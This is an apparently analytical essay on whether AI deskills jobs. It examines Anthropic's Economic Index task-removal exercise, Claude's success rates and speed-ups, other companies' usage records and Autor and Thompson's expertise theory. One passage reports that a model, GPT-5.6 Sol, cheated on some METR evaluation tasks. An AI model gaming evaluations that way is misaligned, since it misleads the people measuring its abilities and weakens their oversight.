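Their answers support the general direction of Anthropic's result. Of the workers who read documents to gather technical information, 61% used AI for it, as did 61% of those who prepare research reports and 58% of those who analyse data to find trends. These activities resemble the analysing and reviewing that technical writers would lose. Physical work and direct dealings with people had some of the lowest rates. So workers, not only students and customers, seem to use AI for tasks that require more schooling.

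The survey gives less support to the property manager's pattern, in which AI does the record-keeping and leaves the rest. Workers tended to use AI less for clerical and administrative tasks than experts' ratings of its abilities would predict, and no one reported using it to record service or repair work, although that result may be based on as few as twenty answers. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidential data and compliance rules limit AI use in clerical jobs. A property manager who keeps their own books may have more freedom to use AI than a clerk, so the survey does not rule out upskilling for that job.

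In the survey, AI use was most common for reading technical documents, yet almost four in ten of the people who read them did so without AI. One travel agent may plan trips with Claude while another has never tried it, so at present it makes little sense to speak of a single change to the whole occupation.

Reweighting the chat records would not settle the matter either. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) shows how researchers can adjust for programmers using Claude more than cooks by weighting the records to match official employment figures. They cannot do the same for tasks within a job, because no representative survey of workers records how much time they spend with AI on each O*NET task. Anthropic's calculation depends on these differences within jobs. Yin and Ogut also point out that such records contain little information about workers whom AI has displaced, such as a travel agent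 who closed the business because customers left, since those workers no longer appear in them.

A researcher could partly check this with Anthropic's January dataset, which divides conversations for individual tasks into work, coursework and personal use, by repeating the exercise using only tasks with enough work conversations. The check would be weakest for rare tasks, because Anthropic withholds figures based on fewer than 15 conversations. For example, a task with 12 work conversations and 8 personal ones would count as covered, but Anthropic would publish neither figure.

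Anthropic's labour-market paper counts a task as covered only if it has enough work-related use. This should exclude most holiday plans and homework, but it would still include an engineer who uses Claude for editing that a technical writer would normally do.

### Is classroom teaching the less skilled part of a teacher's job?

All these difficulties apply to teachers. Anthropic does not name the teaching professions it has in mind, but the references to grants and research suggest that it mainly means university teachers. Primary school teachers do little of either, so they would have few of these tasks to lose.

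Students probably account for a large part of the coverage. Education made up 15% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025, up from 9% in January 2025, and Anthropic describes these as mostly help with coursework and review, along with developing teaching materials. The share in API traffic was only 4%. In the June report, academic papers, educational materials and mathematics are the outputs most characteristic of coursework. A student who asks Claude to assess an essay against the marking criteria has much the same conversation as a teacher who is grading it, but the teacher still has to grade the student's essay and may also have to work out who wrote it.

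Some of the use comes from teachers. Bick and colleagues found that special education teachers used AI more than ratings of its abilities would predict, and they mention that AI can help with lesson planning after little training. It is harder to tell how much of the grading, advising and research in Claude's usage data comes from people who are paid to do it.

If teachers handed over all four covered tasks, their remaining work would count as less skilled because lecturing and managing a classroom score lower, on average, than the tasks they lost. Anthropic gives no scores for these tasks, but its method suggests a reason. Descriptions of research tasks resemble the work of scientists, many of whom have doctorates, whereas descriptions of keeping order in a classroom resemble the work of teaching assistants and childcare workers, who need fewer qualifications. The ranking would then reflect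 the education of people who do similar-sounding work, and would be a poor measure of how hard it is to hold a class's attention.

When Anthropic asked Claude users what AI would never be able to do in their jobs, the most common answers concerned judgement and awareness of context. Respondents also named building trust and managing people, especially those with at least 15 years' experience. These users came from many occupations, and they were describing what AI lacks, which is not necessarily what takes people longest to learn. Still, a teacher needs all of these abilities to run a class, and needs them less to grade similar worksheets, though Anthropic classes that grading as a more skilled task.

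It is also uncertain whether lecturing would remain in the job. Anthropic lists in-person lectures among the things Claude cannot do, but a conversation in which a teacher asks for help with lecture notes can still be matched to the task of lecturing. If at least fifteen conversations matched it in some subject, the exercise would delete lecturing along with grading, and the result for that subject would depend on the scores of the remaining tasks.

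## How well Claude does the harder tasks, and how much of the working day they fill

A conversation about lecture notes can add to a teacher's task coverage even if the notes are useless, so Anthropic also estimated how often Claude succeeds and how much time it saves. In the Claude.ai conversations from November 2025, the speed-up was larger on more demanding requests, but Claude failed on them slightly more often.

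### Speed and success on harder requests

Anthropic defines the speed-up as the time a person would need alone divided by the time the person and Claude need together, so cutting an hour's task to ten minutes is a sixfold speed-up. On Claude.ai, the average speed-up was 9-fold for prompts that take a high-school education to understand and 12-fold for those that take a college degree. Claude succeeded on 70% of tasks below high-school level, such as answering basic questions about products, and on 66% of college-level tasks, such as developing an analysis plan. These levels refer to prompt education rather than predicted task education, the score used in the removal exercise.

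A 9-fold speed-up cuts an hour of high-school-level work to 6 minutes 40 seconds, and a 12-fold speed-up cuts an hour of college-level work to 5 minutes, a difference of less than two minutes. Anthropic found that the speed-up still rises with education after a discount for failures, but the minutes saved are nearly the same. If a failed attempt saves nothing, Claude saves about 36 minutes per hour of college-level work (66% of 55 minutes). For high-school-level work it saves 35 to 37 minutes, assuming a success rate between 66% and 70%.

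Education level also poorly predicts where Claude fails. Claude succeeded on 61% of software development requests and 78% of requests about everyday personal matters, a gap four times as wide as that between education levels. Its success rate is lower in countries where users write more sophisticated prompts. The rate is higher in American states where they do, though that relationship fades once Anthropic controls for other differences.

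### Claude as the judge of its own work

All these estimates come from Claude, which read each transcript and judged how long the task would take a person alone, how long it took with Claude's help, and whether it succeeded. Anthropic had some evidence that these judgements were reasonable. In its earlier work on productivity, Claude's time estimates correlated with actual times for software engineering tasks. For success, Anthropic made the same small comparison with human ratings as for prompt education, and found that Claude's answers to a simple question about success matched those ratings better than its answers to a detailed one. For API traffic, Anthropic used internal and artificial examples.

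A correlation is weak support for a speed-up figure like 12-fold. If Claude doubled every estimate of how long people need alone, the correlation with real times would stay the same, but every speed-up would be twice as large as it should be. Claude's estimate of how long people take with its help, about 15 minutes on average, also leaves out any corrections they make outside the conversation.

The success rate has a similar weakness. A transcript seldom shows whether a reader could follow the manual or whether a court accepted the argument. A user who believes a wrong answer and leaves looks much like one who got a right answer. Such mistakes are probably harder to notice in specialised work. If so, the real gap between simple and college-level tasks is wider than four points.

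Users also choose which tasks to give Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that if people avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, success rates will overstate what it can do across all possible tasks. For example, a lawyer who learns that Claude is unreliable on some point of procedure may stop asking about it, which raises the measured success rate even though Claude hasn't improved. Users' choices can also hide progress, because people may give a better model harder versions of the same task.

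### How success falls as tasks get longer

In API traffic, Claude succeeded on about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take five hours or more. Anthropic's fitted line reaches 50% success at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell much more slowly as tasks got longer, and extending that trend gives 50% success at about 19 hours.

One likely reason for the difference is that people on Claude.ai can break a long task into steps and correct Claude as they go, which a single API request does not allow. Overall success was 67% on Claude.ai and 49% in API traffic. The 19-hour figure therefore describes a person and Claude working together, and does not mean Claude could finish half of all 19-hour assignments alone. Anthropic also fitted the line to averages for whole O*NET tasks, each of which can combine short and long pieces of work.

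METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids the problem of users' choices by giving every model the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model should complete half the time. The horizon was about 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in Anthropic's sample, and about 5 hours for Opus 4.5, which came out just afterwards.

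Anthropic's figures of 3.5 and 19 hours are for models of a year ago, and models have improved a great deal since. In November 2026 METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

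The trend is better established than the exact lengths, since most of the human times in METR's new set are estimates. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data and found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

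METR's tasks are also tidier than the work in most jobs. The older set consists mainly of software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. When METR describes a task as taking two hours, it means two hours for a new hire or freelancer, rather than for someone who already knows the project.

Success in everyday work is lower, even at an AI company. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October 2026 its agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, though part of the rise may come from researchers choosing better what to delegate. Estimated success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of models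 to 25% for writing the code that runs them for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A model's time horizon on METR's tasks is therefore a poor basis for estimating how much of a travel agent's or a teacher's work it could do.

### Effective AI coverage

Effective AI coverage, Anthropic's measure that allows for both success and working time, is a weighted sum:

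effective AI coverage = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here w is a task's share of the worker's time, and p is Claude's success rate on the task, set to zero if the task does not appear in the data. Anthropic took the success rates from Claude.ai, the hours per task from its earlier productivity study, and the frequency of each task from O*NET's surveys of workers.

Suppose a job has nine tasks and Claude covers two of them, which fill 70% of the day. If Claude succeeds 75% of the time, effective coverage is 0.70 × 0.75, or 52.5%, while task coverage is 22%. If Claude instead covered the other seven tasks with the same success rate, task coverage would be 78%, but effective coverage would be 22.5% because those tasks fill 30% of the day.

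Data entry keyers, medical transcriptionists and radiologists all rank higher on effective coverage than on task coverage. Claude covers two of the data entry keyers' nine tasks, but one of the two is reading and entering data from source documents, which takes up most of their time and which Claude does well. Radiologists' two biggest tasks are interpreting images and writing the reports on them, and Claude has high success rates on both. Microbiologists rank lower on effective coverage than on task coverage, because the laboratory research that Claude doesn't cover takes the largest part of their time.

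Teachers and software developers are also less affected than their task coverage suggests, according to Anthropic. For developers, the 61% success rate on software requests is probably part of the reason. The way effective coverage is calculated also contributes. At an average success rate of 67%, covered tasks' share of the working day must be one and a half times their share of the task list before effective coverage exceeds task coverage. If all of a job's tasks appear in the data, its effective coverage will be lower than its task coverage unless Claude always succeeds.

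Measured by working hours, then, Claude can take over the core of a routine job, such as data entry, or a highly trained one, such as radiology. A radiologist who no longer read images or wrote reports would keep the hands-on and administrative work. This is the same pattern as for travel agents, but in a much better-paid profession.

The result for radiologists needs more caution than the one for data entry, because a conversation in which a patient asks Claude to explain a scan report could match a radiologist's task. Claude might explain the report well and still be unable to make the diagnosis. No radiologist judged whether these conversations were successful.

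An average success rate is also a poor guide to how much checking remains. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If Claude failed only on a recognisable kind of scan, a radiologist could leave the other kinds to it. But if it might misread any scan, the radiologist would have to read them all, and effective coverage would overstate the time saved.

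Accounting for Claude's success rates makes the deskilling result smaller but doesn't reverse it. In the earlier example of four technical writing tasks, the average fell by two years when the two covered tasks disappeared. If Claude succeeded at those two tasks two-thirds of the time and the writer did them the rest of the time, the average would fall by one year. The result would reverse only in jobs where Claude failed far more often on high-scoring tasks than on low-scoring ones, and a four-point difference is usually too small to do that.

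### Whether unreliability protects experts

The success rates alone give little support to Anthropic's suggestion that Claude's unreliability could make experts more valuable. Claude fails on about 34% of college-level tasks and 30% of simple ones, so both need almost the same amount of checking.

The argument is stronger when it is about who can check Claude's work. A shop assistant can compare an answer about a product with the label on the box, but a person needs to know the law to notice that a court decision does not support the point Claude cites it for. Checking can also depend on a task that scores low in the removal exercise. For example, a technical writer who has watched an experiment can see that Claude's draft leaves out a step.

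Checking also takes time that Anthropic's estimates mostly leave out. When Anthropic multiplied the time saved on each task by the task's success rate, its forecast of extra productivity growth fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API. This adjustment reduces the benefit of unreliable tasks, but it doesn't separately subtract the time spent finding out which attempts failed. The forecast fell further, to 0.8 points for Claude.ai and 0.6 for the API, when Anthropic also assumed that the tasks in a job depend on one another, so that slow ones hold up the rest. If checking is one of the slow tasks, people who do it well should be worth more to an employer.

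Better models do not necessarily make checking easier. In June 2026 METR could not give a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model had cheated on some of the tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR's tasks have automatic scoring, but it still relies on human reviewers to settle such cases.

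The November measurements included a few tasks that depend on judgement, and models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is fairly close to what an expert does when reviewing someone's work. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The research group Epoch AI had a similar result when it tested six models, including the two strongest, on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

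This protection may not last. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where every model had been clearly below it a year before. METR has too few judgement tasks to say how fast models will improve on them.

Experts could also lose work well before models match their judgement. At a success rate of 66%, a reviewer finds 34 faulty pieces in every hundred. At 98% there would be two, and an employer might check only a sample, or have one person review the output of many systems, as in Gupta and Kumar's imagined bookkeeping firm. OpenAI's agents still needed closer supervision on long tasks in September 2026, when more than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention (Fortune, 2026). As that share falls, employers will need fewer reviewers unless the amount of work grows or the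 law requires a person to sign off each result. The remaining reviewers may need as much expertise as before.

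## What later Claude data and other companies' usage records show

Anthropic published two more Economic Index reports in 2026, in March and June, but neither repeats the task-removal exercise in its main text. The newer records can still show whether the list of tasks behind the January result has changed, and how much of each task people hand over to Claude. Records from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI help show whether the pattern is specific to Claude's users.

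### Simpler requests, but almost the same tasks

For the March report, Anthropic sampled a million records each from Claude.ai and the API, covering 5 to 12 February 2026. Requests on Claude.ai had become slightly less demanding since November. Anthropic values a task at the average hourly wage of the American workers who do it, and the average value fell from $49.3 to $47.9. The average schooling needed to understand a prompt fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years.

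These changes are weak evidence about work. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because many students were on holiday, so work stayed at about 46%. Anthropic attributes the lower average wage mostly to simple factual questions, such as sports results and the weather, and to programming that moved from Claude.ai to the API. Such questions can lower the average even if nobody's job changes.

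The January result depends on which tasks appear in the data, not on how often they appear. The list of tasks hardly changed in February, when almost all the tasks in the sample had appeared in earlier ones. With all samples combined, the share of occupations with at least a quarter of their tasks covered stayed at about 49%. If Anthropic had repeated the analysis in March with the same method, it would probably have deleted nearly the same tasks and reached nearly the same result.

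People who have used Claude longer also tend to make more demanding requests. The years of education reflected in their prompts rise by almost one for each year since they signed up. People who joined at least six months before the sample were more likely than newer users to use Claude for work and to refine a result with it, and less likely to delegate a task in one instruction. Their conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and 4 points when it also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country.

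Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better with practice. If so, today's newcomers should bring harder work later, and the fall in average difficulty could reverse. But early users may have had more technical jobs, and people who got little from Claude may have stopped using it and dropped out of the data. Following the same people over time would help separate these explanations.

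### Coverage in other records

People use Google's Gemini for a similar breadth of tasks to Claude. In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 15 million interactions with Gemini models from two weeks in April 2026. They counted a task as covered if at least 25 people had used Gemini for it. They found that 30% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks covered, 11% had at least half and 3% had at least three-quarters. The early figures for Claude from Handa and colleagues were 36%, 11% and 4%.

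An independent study, *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026), found that only 0.4% of occupations had at least three-quarters of their tasks covered, a tenth of Anthropic's early figure. It matched about 790,000 work-related conversations to O*NET tasks, allowing up to three tasks for each. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats.

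The two figures are not strictly comparable because WildChat is smaller, includes models as old as GPT-3.5 and required a different threshold. Still, jobs with nearly all their tasks covered are rare in all three datasets, and those are the jobs for which the removal exercise is least stable.

Somerstep and colleagues also tested all-mpnet-base-v2, the language model that Anthropic used to turn task statements into numbers for its skill scores. They checked whether tasks that O*NET places close together had similar numbers. The correlation was only 0.2, compared with 0.25 and 0.31 for two newer models. This result is a reason not to rely on small differences between skill scores, such as those between the travel agents' tasks. It doesn't show that the scores are wrong, because the test did not involve schooling.

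### Is the work nonroutine, or just desk work?

Iscenko and colleagues come closest to testing the old expectation that computers take routine work. They had a Gemini model sort every O*NET task as routine or nonroutine, and as cognitive, manual or interpersonal. Nonroutine cognitive tasks, such as hypothesis testing and creative design, make up 35% of the O*NET list but 65% of Gemini's work-related use.

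Much of that difference comes from the low use of AI for physical and interpersonal work. Cognitive tasks, routine and nonroutine together, make up about half of the list but 86% of Gemini use. Within cognitive work, nonroutine tasks account for roughly 70% of the list and 76% of use, a much smaller difference.

Some people in manual trades use AI for the parts of the work that need judgement. The Gemini records include thousands of conversations about interpreting test results and error messages from industrial machines, and more than ten thousand about a car mechanic's work, such as testing components and rewiring systems. In most conversations about manual tasks, people were looking for information or learning how to do something. A mechanic who gets help with a diagnosis still has to make the repair, and may need to judge whether the diagnosis is right.

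Iscenko and colleagues also scored tasks with Autor and Thompson's measure of expertise, which rates a task higher when its description uses rarer and more specialised words. Gemini use was relatively higher for tasks with low to middling scores than for those with the highest scores. The most over-represented tasks were nonroutine cognitive tasks that scored low on expertise, such as rewriting news reports in a particular language or writing specifications for goods to buy.

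This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that covered tasks require more schooling than average. Both could be true if Claude and Gemini mostly help with work that graduates do but that O*NET can describe in ordinary words. Iscenko and colleagues' method may also exaggerate the result. Within each quarter of the expertise scale, they divided a category's share of use by its share of tasks. Suppose, using invented figures, that nonroutine cognitive tasks made up 20% of the lowest quarter and 60% of the highest. The ratio could then reach 5 in the lowest quarter but no more than 1.7 in the highest. Low-expertise work probably does include fewer such tasks.

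The studies' findings on pay are closer than their headline numbers look. In the Gemini data, an occupation with 1% higher median earnings has more than 2.5% more use per worker. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found only a weak correlation (0.13) between an occupation's wage and how applicable AI is to it. They analysed 200,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from 2024, counted each activity that passed a low threshold of use, and adjusted for how often Copilot completed it and how much of it Copilot could help with. Well-paid workers may therefore use AI much more often, even though it can help with some part of most people's jobs.

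Neither result shows which parts of a job people use AI for. When a financial analyst asks Gemini to tidy up a spreadsheet, the request counts as use in a well-paid occupation, no matter how routine it is.

### Help with a task and handing it over

Deleting a task from a job makes most sense if the worker has stopped doing it. In the Gemini data, this seems more common for routine work. Iscenko and colleagues estimate that people tried to have AI do all or a major part of a task in more than a quarter of conversations about routine cognitive work, but in less than a tenth of those about nonroutine cognitive work. People more often wanted a partial draft, a review, ideas or information.

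They call this classification preliminary, because a model assigned one purpose to each group of similar conversations, and a group can contain several purposes. But if the difference is real, the January exercise probably overstates how much skilled work leaves a job. It removes a technical writer's analysis and a property manager's record-keeping to the same extent, although people may be much more likely to delegate the record-keeping.

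Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, also conclude that complete delegation is uncommon. They had two language models judge what current AI agents could do with each O*NET task, so their numbers are estimates of ability rather than records of use. Weighted by global employment, 35.2% of task time was at least partly delegable, but only 2.5% was fully delegable.

Anthropic's June report suggests that people remain involved in better-paid work. In work conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations, Claude produced 1.34 times as much output per turn as in those matched to the worst-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic argues that this looks more like helping workers than displacing them, because users do more when Claude does more.

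More turns could also mean that Claude needed more correction, or that the product was larger. Anthropic found that the kind of output explains about 44% of the relationship between an occupation's wage and the amount of text Claude processes and generates. The relationship also has large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks use about a twentieth as much text. Because the comparison is between occupations, it cannot show whether marketing managers, for example, stay more involved in the harder parts of their work.

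How much people delegate also depends on the product. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself, sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming and other computer work, score 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks. About two-thirds of this difference arises because people delegate the same kinds of work more fully in Claude Code. For example, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, but only a single prompt in Claude Code. The user involvement that Anthropic sees in better-paid work could therefore shrink as people move from chat to agents, even if the tasks stay the same.

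### Business use through the API

API traffic, which is mostly automation, contains more routine office work than Claude.ai does. Office and administrative work had risen to 13% of API traffic by November 2025, or 15% by another Anthropic count. The March report mentions automated support for payment and billing problems as a common use. It also found that the share of sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, had at least doubled in three months, as had the share of financial market monitoring.

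The routine side of Claude's work may thus be larger in the API than in the Claude.ai data behind the January result. Adding API data would change that result only if businesses used Claude for tasks that hardly anyone brings to Claude.ai, because more billing queries make no difference if that task is already on the list. But when software answers a billing query, a customer service worker has nothing left to do on it, so in this case a routine task has left a person's job.

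The evidence on whether API traffic is becoming more routine is mixed. The share of computer and mathematical tasks in API traffic grew by 14% between August 2025 and February 2026, and the average wage of API tasks rose while that of Claude.ai tasks fell. The automated share of API traffic also fell sharply by February. These trends are harder to interpret because Claude Code breaks a programming job into many small requests, and Anthropic labels each one as a separate task.

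### Which jobs people build agents for

Writing instructions for an AI agent takes more commitment than asking a question, so published instructions offer different evidence of delegation. *Who Delegates to AI?* compares about 888,000 of these files from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, with O*NET's tasks. It scores 748 occupations by how closely their tasks resemble what the agents do.

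Technical writers have the sixth-highest score, behind programmers, management analysts and a few others. This fits the January finding that much of their work is open to AI. But most people who publish these files are programmers, who need documentation for their own software, so the score may reflect programmers' needs more than technical writers' choices. The score is also an average for the whole occupation, so it doesn't show whether agents take over the harder tasks.

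The score rises with pay among jobs that require a bachelor's degree or less, but falls with pay among those that require at least a master's degree. Doubling the wage is associated with a score about 0.025 higher in bachelor's-level jobs and about 0.013 lower in master's-level jobs, on a scale that runs from 0.04 to 0.19, when AI's estimated ability to speed up the work is held constant. Handa and colleagues found a similar drop in Claude use among occupations that need the longest training. The study suggests that such work may be hard to specify in advance, or that professionals may have more control over whether to turn it into a procedure.

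Old predictions about routine work don't help much in guessing where people build agents. *Who Delegates to AI?* divides occupations into high and low scores and compares the high group with the jobs that economists rated in 2017 as most at risk from computers. Of the occupations in either group, 33% are in both, the same overlap expected from two unrelated groups that each contain half of all occupations. The scores also correlate only weakly (0.256) with use of Claude, so the jobs that people discuss with Claude are often not the ones they build agents for.

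### What users contribute in Claude Code

The comparisons so far treat a task as one piece of work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at how people and Claude divide the decisions within a task. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each session and listed the important decisions. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

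Writing code is skilled work by the schooling measure, so Claude is not just taking the easy part. But users still need to know their own field. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow. Claude writes the script using the accountant's rules. A removal exercise that deletes or keeps whole tasks would not capture this division of work within a task.

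Claude also rated how much expertise users showed in each task. Sessions rated as novice succeeded, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time. At intermediate level and above, the rate was 28% to 33% when Anthropic compared sessions with similar work, value and dates. Most of the improvement came with a working knowledge of the subject, between novice and intermediate. A programming background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

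The link between expertise and success may partly result from the method. Claude judged both from the same transcript, and a user who gives precise instructions and confirms the result can score well on both. Anthropic also did not observe whether anyone later used the code. Still, the ratings suggest that users' knowledge affects the result even when they write little or no code themselves.

Work in Claude Code became more valuable over these months, in contrast to the trend on Claude.ai. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. Anthropic compared the tasks with freelance job postings and estimated that the average session's value rose by 27%. People seem to have given Claude more demanding work in Claude Code while casual use grew on Claude.ai.

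Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft had earlier distinguished a user's goal from the AI's action. If someone asks Copilot how to fix a computer, the user is resolving a technical problem and Copilot is advising on technology. In 40% of the Bing Copilot conversations, they found no overlap between the user's work activities and the AI's. A single label for such a conversation could therefore describe either the work the person is still doing or the work the AI has taken over.

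### Property managers and junior staff

Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Enterprise*, studied M365 Copilot Chat, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, mostly with data from February 2026. Their data give a more direct view of property managers because they grouped users by job title, which Anthropic could not do with its January data. In real estate and property management, 38% of requests were for refining existing text, 30% for information, 11% for new content and only 3% for analysis.

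Property managers seem to use Copilot mostly for writing and finding information, which differs somewhat from the record-keeping that Claude takes over in Anthropic's calculation. Some of the writing could be letters to tenants or proposals to a board, which are closer to negotiation than to bookkeeping. But the data leave out AI features that people use directly inside a document or spreadsheet, where managers may keep their accounts.

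Across all occupations, people often used Copilot to record information, but less often than Counts and colleagues expected from the number of workers who do that task. Making decisions and solving problems was slightly more common than expected. At the banks they studied, negotiating contracts did not appear in Copilot use often enough to be counted. The property manager may therefore keep the negotiating, as Anthropic's result implies, but the Copilot records give less support to the idea that AI mainly takes over record-keeping.

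Whether AI takes hard or routine work could depend as much on who uses it within an organisation as on which job they have. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined records from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. One part of the analysis covered more than 1,500 organisations and 17 million messages. People at all levels of seniority used it, but early-career workers used it especially intensively. O*NET lists the same tasks for junior and senior technical writers, even if the junior ones do most of the checking and the senior ones decide what a manual should cover. If most of the use comes from junior staff, AI could be taking the simpler part of an occupation's work even when the tasks it covers score high for the occupation as a whole.

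## What theory and four decades of automation predict for each pattern

Usage records can't show what happens to a travel agent's pay when they no longer plan trips, so Anthropic based its predictions about pay and employment on the theory that inspired its task-removal exercise. In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson argue that automating a job's expert tasks lowers pay and opens the job to more workers, while automating its easier tasks raises pay and reduces employment. Their evidence comes from American jobs between 1980 and 2018, when computers were the new technology.

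### How the theory works

Expertise here means the ability to do particular tasks. In the model, all tasks lie on one scale, and each worker can do every task up to a certain point and none above it. In lecture slides of the same title, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare crossing guards with air traffic controllers, whose median US earnings are $36,370 and $137,380 respectively. A controller could guard a crossing, but few crossing guards could direct aircraft.

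Each job combines tasks of different levels, and one worker must do all those that machines don't. In simplified form, a worker with n tasks produces

y = n × (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

where each x is the amount done of one task. Because the x's are multiplied together, a worker who can't do one of the tasks produces nothing. The hardest task left for people therefore decides who can hold the job. Every job also includes some generic tasks, such as greeting customers, which anyone can do and which the model never automates.

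If a machine takes over one of the easier tasks in a job and leaves the hardest, the same people qualify as before. They have more time for the rest of the work and produce more, so their pay rises. Less expert workers still can't enter the job and push pay back down. Theory predicts this kind of pay increase for property managers.

If machines take over all the expert tasks, workers also produce more, but anyone can now do the remaining work. People move in from lower-paid jobs until the pay is no better than in the jobs they left. Employment rises sharply and pay falls, which is an extreme form of the prediction for travel agents. Experienced agents lose, while newcomers gain because the job used to be closed to them.

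The prediction of lower employment for property managers is less direct. Autor and Thompson write that rising requirements shrink the pool of qualified people, but in their formal model the number of workers in such a job stays constant and falls only relative to the number in jobs that have become easier to enter. If property managers always had to negotiate, automating the bookkeeping doesn't disqualify anyone who could already do the job.

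### Measuring expertise by vocabulary

To test the theory, Autor and Thompson scored each task by the words in its description. Specialists develop words for things they discuss often and other people rarely do, so a rare word that belongs to one field suggests expertise. "Elasticity", for example, nearly always appears in writing about economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it counts for less because it appears in writing on many subjects. The word frequencies come from a guide to about 60,000 samples of text used in American education, with a correction for simple words that seldom appear in print, such as "mop".

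They report expertise in standard deviations, a measure of how widely occupations differ. Proofreaders are at −0.41 and electricians at 0.91, and half of American employment falls between them. An occupation one standard deviation higher paid about 18% more (16 log points) in 1980 and about 36% more (31 log points) in 2018. The relationship was weaker but still clear among occupations whose workers had similar schooling.

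Scores for single tasks can be strange. Putting a sticker on cars that pass inspection scores 2.4, while balancing the gameplay of a video game scores 0.6. The measure also works badly for managers, the only one of twelve broad groups in which higher scores went with lower pay. Autor and Thompson suspect that vague task descriptions, such as "improve efficiency", are the cause. This matters for property managers, because O*NET describes much of the work they would keep, such as meeting with boards, in everyday words.

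### What happened to the clerks

The 1977 tasks come from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, O*NET's predecessor, and the 2018 tasks from O*NET. Autor and Thompson converted each description to a list of numbers, as Anthropic later did, and looked for close matches between the two years. They counted a 1977 task without a match as removed and a 2018 task without a match as added. File clerks, for example, lost the task of punching data onto cards and gained the task of entering it into computers. They then compared these changes with pay and employment in 303 occupations.

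Their main example is two clerical jobs that both included many tasks computers could do. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping but still solved problems in the accounts. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications, but still did the counting, stocking and weighing.

| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
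|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

In 1980, inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks. By 2018, the number of inventory clerks had nearly tripled and their pay had fallen by 13%, while the number of accounting clerks had fallen by almost a third and their pay had risen by 39%.

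In the Autor and Thompson slides, the number of proofreaders, who lost mostly simple tasks, fell 60% between 1980 and 2018, while their pay rose 44%, compared with 20% in other occupations. The number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs more than tripled, and their pay rose only 16%. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson attributes this to satellite navigation, which replaced drivers' knowledge of the streets. But ride-hailing apps spread in the same period and also brought in new drivers and customers.

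### How strong the historical pattern is

Across all 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson found that a rise of one standard deviation in expertise was associated with nearly 20% higher pay, and a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation with about 5% less employment over a decade. Both estimates hold the number of tasks constant, and both are in the direction the theory predicts.

The pattern is a poor guide to any single job, though, because changes in expertise alone account for about 3.5% of the differences between occupations in pay growth and about 2.3% of those in employment growth. The clerks fit the theory far better than most occupations do. An occupation's average pay can also rise either because its workers get raises or because its worst-paid workers leave, and the data were not precise enough to separate the two.

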